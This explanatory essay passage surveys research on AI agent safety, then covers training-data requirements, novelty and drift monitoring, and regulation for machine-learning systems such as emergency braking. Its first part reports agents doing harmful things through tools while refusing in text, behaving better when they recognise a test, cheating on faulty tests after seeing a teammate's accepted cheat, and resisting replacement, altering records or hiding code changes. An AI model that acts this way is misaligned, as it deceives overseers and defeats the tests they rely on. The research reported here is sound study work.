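*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases in which models refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool. Instructions stressing safety increased refusals in text, but in the main comparison they did not significantly improve the tool calls of any of the six models. The paper hypothesizes that partly separate internal processes produce a model's text and tool calls, and that safety training has mostly affected the text.

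Adding agent tasks to the training data may not be enough to make a model safe on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones. One reason is that what counts as safe depends on the task. For example, learning not to delete a customer's files does not teach an agent which emails are confidential.

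Evidence about later training is more encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether training agents to be more helpful would undo their safety training. The researchers expected a dramatic loss, but the agents kept 84 per cent of their safety gains. This result is compatible with the previous finding if safety training lasts on familiar tasks but transfers poorly to unfamiliar ones.

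The same shift affects models that score or filter answers. Kutasov and colleagues tried using Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, to select good training examples of agents in ethical dilemmas. It did worse than a language model that checked whether the agent had behaved well, probably because it was poorly calibrated for such situations. A safety classifier with a threshold chosen on chat could also fail on tool calls, just as the virtual assistant's accuracy fell when more requests came from outside its scope.

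### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if a model behaves the same way in use. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10 per cent of risky situations, but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

instead of the true 10 per cent.

Models can often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the open Olmo models at successive stages of training and found signs of this ability already after pretraining. The signs grew during fine-tuning on examples and then remained stable. Safety training data may therefore contribute to this ability, perhaps because many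 of the examples look like tests.

How test awareness affects behaviour is less certain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that one group artificially changed models' awareness of a test and found that this altered their safety-relevant behaviour, but in different directions for different models. Another group added or removed written remarks about being in a test and found small effects at most. The example above therefore shows an error that could occur, but doesn't estimate the typical error. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, since its activations can contain information that it never puts into words.

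### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Most safety tests involve one agent at a time. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents that could see one another's work, mostly with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

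| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer's decision (nearly always rejection) | 34% |

The weights were the same in every case, so the difference in behavior came from a shift in the inputs. An agent that passes a test when working alone may fail it when a shared record contains a colleague's bad work. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm similarly drops a constraint after one demonstrator breaks it, but these agents were given the rule in writing.

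Vaid considers two explanations, and both probably contribute. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Of 68 lone agents who read only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. The second is that a teammate's cheat shows the agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected.

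Vaid also used a probe on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs of permission. On a scale where 1 means an explicit statement that cheating is allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The probe was also fitted to explicit permission, so it may not measure the same thing in a record that contains none.

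Early warnings reduced cheating. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest teammate's warning and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The rates vary greatly with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the study does not show how often such cheating starts in ordinary work.

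### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Examples alone often fit more than one rule, as the demonstrations on the grid did. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one model on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

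They then applied the method to the fictional company tests, using documents that explained why an AI should accept being replaced. The table gives the share of misaligned actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and it shows a much smaller gain on Qwen3 than the fall from 54 per cent suggests. With far more example conversations, training on written reasoning did about as well as the other method, and both came close to zero. Explanations may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, although the test was too easy for models trained on that many examples to reveal any remaining difference.

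Li and colleagues also compared adding explanations to a set of five rules with adding subrules of the same total length. Both reduced misalignment. With the five rules alone, Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policy to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12 per cent and explanations to 2 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations that resembled the misalignment tests, with answers in which the agent behaved well. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also discussed the agent's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A dataset of advice to users did about as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. That result matters more, because training on situations that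 resemble a test makes the test a poor guide to behaviour in other situations.

Reasons are probably not the only cause of this improvement, and the quality of an explanation seems to matter as much as its presence. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote its answers, training on the advice dataset left the misalignment rate at 19 per cent, even though Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when it first wrote the answers.

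OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 2026 version builds the guidance around five values so that models can use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It is too early to judge the change by its results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that current models do not yet fully follow the new version and that OpenAI is still exploring ways to train them on it.

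In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach little about hard cases. The driver who prefers 12 m/s poses the same problem. Explanations can help a model extend a rule, but developers still need examples close to the rule's boundary to check that it has done so correctly.

Anthropic's results also apply only to the failures it tested. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else.

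## Dataset requirements and monitoring in operation

Anthropic found those failures by looking beyond its existing tests. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices try to find such gaps earlier by specifying what a dataset must contain before anyone trains a model on it. They also monitor the finished system, because no dataset covers every situation that will arise in operation.

### Nine dataset properties

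Data-quality standards are older than this practice, but they were written for ordinary records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fifteen characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012, a general standard from 2008. They include accuracy, completeness and currentness but not representativeness, so a well-kept log of only daytime driving might satisfy all fifteen.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) filled this gap in December 2024 with the specification ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues list the specification's nine dataset properties and the evidence they would accept for each. The last column of the table matches the properties to the four faults.

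| Property | Evidence | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, checks on labels, or a measured rate of label errors | Measuring the wrong thing |
| Correctness | Signs that the data match the real phenomenon | Measuring the wrong thing |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Measuring the wrong thing |
| Completeness | Coverage targets, and checks for missing metadata | Too few examples, unrepresentative sample |
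| Representativeness | Comparison of the dataset's make-up with the intended operational design domain | Unrepresentative sample |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing, drift and new versions | Difference between data and use |
| Independence | Rules that keep training and test data apart | None directly, but it prevents leakage |
| Traceability | Records that let others reconstruct how developers used the data | None directly |
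| Verifiability | Objective checks, preferably ones a machine can run | None directly |

Sample size has no row of its own, so engineers have to address it in individual requirements. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, a real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames, which is only about 73 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Another requires 10,000 fully annotated images, but these could all show the same sunny street. A third excludes pedestrians who are more than 70 per cent hidden, which removes the hardest cases. These are teaching examples, and a real project would combine many more requirements, but the third could create a selection bias unless another requirement covered the pedestrians it excludes.

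Abbaspour and colleagues also looked for evidence of the nine properties in three well-known driving datasets: KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. All three had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. These gaps are not a serious fault in a public benchmark, which doesn't have to match any particular car's operating conditions, but a company that trains a product on one of these datasets has to supply the missing evidence itself.

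### From a hazard to a dataset: pedestrians at night

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides a complete set of requirements, data and test evidence for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian. SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow: rural roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, and no more than one pedestrian. It could be extended to night driving roughly as follows.

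1. **Hazard.** The car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as very severe, but note that the driver can still brake. They also consider the opposite hazard, "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver has no chance to counteract.
2. **System requirement.** The car must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
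3. **Detector requirement.** In daylight, SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m. The night version applies this limit separately to streets with lamps and to roads lit only by headlights, so that good results on one cannot hide bad results on the other.
4. **Dataset requirement.** The images must show pedestrians in both kinds of lighting, in dark and light clothing, at every distance from 10 to 100 m. Because annotators overlook people in the dark, the labels must come partly from another instrument, such as a thermal camera.
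5. **Evidence.** By the rule of three, the detector must find 43 separate pedestrians without a miss to support the 7 per cent limit. With two kinds of lighting and two of clothing, that makes 172 pedestrians.
6. **Decision.** If the detector passes under street lamps but fails on dark roads, engineers can collect more images, lower the permitted speed there or exclude dark roads from the operational design domain.

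The 7 per cent limit on misses is stricter than it sounds, because it applies to single images and the camera takes ten a second. SMIRK also requires that in 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once. If it missed 7 per cent of images independently, only 95.8 per cent of runs would pass. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to reduce its misses to about 3.3 per cent. Misses at night would not be independent, though, because a dark coat makes a pedestrian hard to detect in every image, so the evidence in step 5 has to count pedestrians rather than images.

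SMIRK's own data illustrate the difference. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians by having eight simulated figures walk through the same 616 situations. They used different figures for training and testing to avoid leakage. The training data contain three adults, and the final verification data contain three other figures, including the dataset's only child. The 1,848 verification scenarios are good evidence about angles and distances, but they include only three examples of clothing and body shape.

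### AMLAS and training data as a specification

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed at the University of York and describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and lists the assumptions behind that link. Together these arguments form a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case for SMIRK required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

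In the data stage, engineers write requirements of four kinds:

- Relevance: the data must match the intended use. X-rays for a British diagnostic tool should come from the types of machine in British hospitals.
- Completeness: the data must cover the ways in which conditions vary, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting.
- Accuracy: labels must be right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.
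- Balance: no important group may be too small. They give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6 per cent male.

The team then assembles three datasets. Developers train the model on one and test it on another. The people who collect the third, the verification set, look for realistic ways to make the model fail. This set stays hidden from the developers because, if they saw a failing image, they could train the model to handle that image without fixing the general weakness behind it.

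Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A single image of each would give almost no information about error rates. Bounding the error at 1 per cent in every combination would take 300 images of each, or about 5 million in all. They accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, but require engineers to find the gaps and explain why each one is tolerable.

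The National Academies point out that training examples serve as a learned component's specification. A gap in the examples is thus a gap in the specification, and it is harder to spot than a gap in a document. A reviewer may notice that a ten-page specification never mentions pedestrians on crutches, but is unlikely to notice that a million photographs don't show any. The report therefore finds that engineers should specify how much data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary.

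The National Academies recommend estimating how much data is needed from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose a detector's error is 8 per cent with 10,000 images and 4 per cent with 40,000. If the trend continues, each halving of the error takes four times as many images, so an error of 1 per cent needs 640,000. This extrapolation may be wrong, and it applies only to situations like those in the first 40,000 images. The National Academies also suggest that several teams write data requirements independently, to find missing dimensions. If one team lists crutches and the others do not, the omission is found before data collection begins.

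### What law and regulators require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, and check the data for biases and gaps. The article sets no numerical thresholds. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* also uses the phrase "sufficiently representative" and leaves the engineer to derive the amount of data from the harm that an error would cause.

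These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and border control, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that forms part of products covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review also warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause.

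The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data for this purpose. A hospital, for example, can find out whether its model fails disabled patients only if it is allowed to use records of who is disabled.

Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside Article 10, because the Act leaves them to their own approval laws. The EU Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in March 2024 under which applicants show that their data are complete and representative of the operational design domain. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

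For medical devices, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain agreed on ten principles in 2021, including that data should represent the intended patients and that training and test sets should be independent. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed more detailed guidance on how manufacturers should describe their data. In December 2024, it had finalised guidance that lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to a model, such as retraining it on new data. The manufacturer must state beforehand how it will test each change, and can then respond to a shift in the data without a new application every time.

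### Limits on where a system may run

The simplest protection in operation is to keep a system out of conditions its training data don't cover. Some limits need no learned model, since a car can use a clock and a map to avoid unlit roads after sunset. Others, such as a ban on driving in fog, depend on a detector that can be wrong.

According to the National Academies, engineers build such a detector by collecting examples of every way the system could leave its permitted conditions, so that the examples "surround" the domain, and training a classifier to recognise the boundary. They then choose a threshold, balancing unnecessary stops in mist against the risk of letting the car drive into fog. The estimated error rate is valid only if the examples outside the boundary resemble the departures that will occur in operation. A team that thought of fog, snow and rain but not wildfire smoke would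 have no estimate for smoke.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can also occur within the permitted conditions. For example, a car driving on a clear day may encounter a type of vehicle that appears in no training image. Engineers therefore add a novelty detector, which compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input differs too much.

SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle:

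1. The first half compresses the camera image by about 97 per cent.
2. The second half tries to rebuild the original from what remains.
3. The software squares the difference between the two at each point and averages the results.
4. If the average exceeds 0.004, it treats the image as unfamiliar.

The network learned to compress images like those in its training data, so it should rebuild such images well and others badly. Borg and colleagues found the results for close-up images so unreliable that they switched the detector off for objects less than 10 m away.

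Published error rates for novelty detectors depend heavily on the test. In 2018 Liang, Li and Srikant evaluated a detector called ODIN on a network that recognises ten kinds of object. When set to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7 per cent for a simpler method. Detectors have improved since, but even those error rates would cause problems on the road because most alarms would be false. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, the detector would correctly flag 96 of every 100,000 images and wrongly flag nearly 5,000, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but would also delay the real ones.

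The miss rate is harder to trust than the false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary driving data, which is plentiful. They need unfamiliar inputs to measure misses, and once they have collected some, it is usually better to train on them. The National Academies conclude that estimating a miss rate requires assuming that future novelties will resemble those in the test, and that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

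They also explain why some novel inputs go undetected. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If every lorry in the training data was upright, the network did not need to represent a lorry's angle, so its features may not distinguish a lorry lying on its side from an upright one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch every mistake, because a model can be right about something new and wrong about something familiar. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 10,000 images:

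| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,310 | 190 |
| Unfamiliar image | 400 | 100 |

The novelty detector flags all 500 unfamiliar images, but the pedestrian detector is right in 400 of them. Of the pedestrian detector's 290 errors, 190 are in familiar images, which raise no alarm. Familiar scenes can still be hard, for example when a pedestrian is half hidden at dusk. The pedestrian detector's error rate is 20 per cent on unfamiliar images and only 2 per cent on familiar ones, but there are so many familiar images that they account for most of the errors.

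Detecting errors on familiar inputs requires a different tool, a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a well-calibrated model, predictions given a probability of 99 per cent are right 99 per cent of the time. The National Academies note that calibrating a model takes relatively little data, but that these data must closely resemble the conditions of use. Conformal prediction also depends on this resemblance. Uncertainty measures and detectors of unfamiliar inputs cannot replace each other, since a model can assign high confidence to its prediction for an image unlike anything in its training data.

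### Noticing that conditions have changed

Novelty detectors judge one input at a time. Drift tests look for gradual changes across many, and the most direct kind compares the model's recent error rate with its old one. That requires correct answers for recent cases. If the error rate was p₀ and engineers want to notice a rise to p₁, the number of labelled cases they need is about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

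The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise. For a doubling of the error rate, the formula comes to roughly 8 divided by the old rate:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Labelled cases needed | Time at 100 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 800 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 80 days |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 8 million | 220 years |

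Monitoring detects a rise in a model's error rate by counting errors. In 800 cases, a model with the original error rate of 1 per cent makes about 8 errors, and one whose rate has doubled makes about 16. With fewer cases, chance could easily account for the difference. The lower the original error rate, the longer it takes to detect that it has doubled, because errors accumulate more slowly.

Some labels can be collected without human annotation. The National Academies point out that a car's prediction of where a cyclist will go can be checked within a few seconds against where the cyclist went. A large fleet could collect 8 million such cases quickly. Crashes also provide labels without annotation, but a test that relies on them detects the change by counting the harm it was meant to prevent. If the car misses a pedestrian but doesn't hit them, there is no label unless someone reviews the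 recording.

Engineers can test for changes in the inputs without labels, and often with far fewer cases. In the earlier detector example, night driving rose from 5 to 40 per cent of use. If engineers checked 20 randomly chosen moments and raised an alarm when at least four were at night, they would detect this change 98 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent. For images with thousands of features, Abbaspour and colleagues describe tests that compare a network's internal representations of old and new inputs, or track whether its confidence is falling.

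Input tests flag harmless changes, such as a new fashion in coats, and miss concept shift. To detect worn brakes, for example, engineers need a brake sensor or a regular stopping test.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run every day, raises about 18 false alarms a year when nothing is wrong. Staff who have investigated many false alarms may examine the next alarm less carefully. Engineers can set a stricter threshold, but they then need more cases to detect a real change.

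Retraining is one response to drift, but Abbaspour and colleagues warn that it can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified. A model retrained to handle snow may do worse in rain, for example, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

### A safe fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. SMIRK does not brake when its novelty detector rejects an image as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues chose this to avoid ghost braking, and it makes some sense in a car whose driver is supposed to be watching the road. But a pedestrian in an unusual costume may also look unfamiliar. Suppose the pedestrian detector finds 97 per cent of pedestrians and the novelty detector wrongly rejects 5 per cent of those. The whole system then misses about 8 per cent of pedestrians, which exceeds the 7 per cent limit, although the pedestrian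 detector alone misses only 3 per cent.

The same choice would be indefensible in a car with no driver, and the National Academies recommend the opposite. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the car should slow down and approach until it can. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should give it a wide margin. Slowing down does little harm when the alarm is false, so the car can use a sensitive detector. An emergency stop on a motorway is a much worse response to a false alarm.

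The fallback needs requirements and tests like any other component, including tests of many alarms at once. Waymo's cars had a fallback for dark traffic signals, which was to send a request to a person. This was reasonable, but it failed when a power cut caused all the cars to send requests at the same time.

### Does the evidence prove that a system is safe?

There is good reason to doubt that documenting this process proves anything about safety. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concedes that detailed requirements guaranteeing an acceptably low risk are not possible, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It calls instead for an argument specific to each project. Hawkins and colleagues likewise accept that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. SMIRK has a complete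 safety case, yet Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Neither team shows that systems developed with AMLAS have fewer accidents than others.

A written safety argument gives critics something to challenge. The templates for safety arguments that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at the consultancy Adelard make such challenges part of the argument. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and distinguish reasons to think the claim false from reasons to think the evidence weak. If the claim is that a detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians at night, a run of misses on dark roads would be a reason to think it false. The possibility that annotators overlooked the same people as the detector would be a reason to think the evidence weak. The engineers must answer each defeater with new evidence, such as thermal images, or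 lower their confidence in the claim.

Searching for defeaters works only if the people searching want to find them, and a company under pressure to launch may not. Independent verification teams help, as do regulators who can refuse approval. Recorded doubts also need to trigger a required response. Columbia's engineers stated on their slide that the foam was far outside the test data, but no rule specified a response. If the shuttle's wing had to be inspected whenever a model was used outside its validated range, the warning would have led to an inspection without anyone having to prove that the damage was dangerous.
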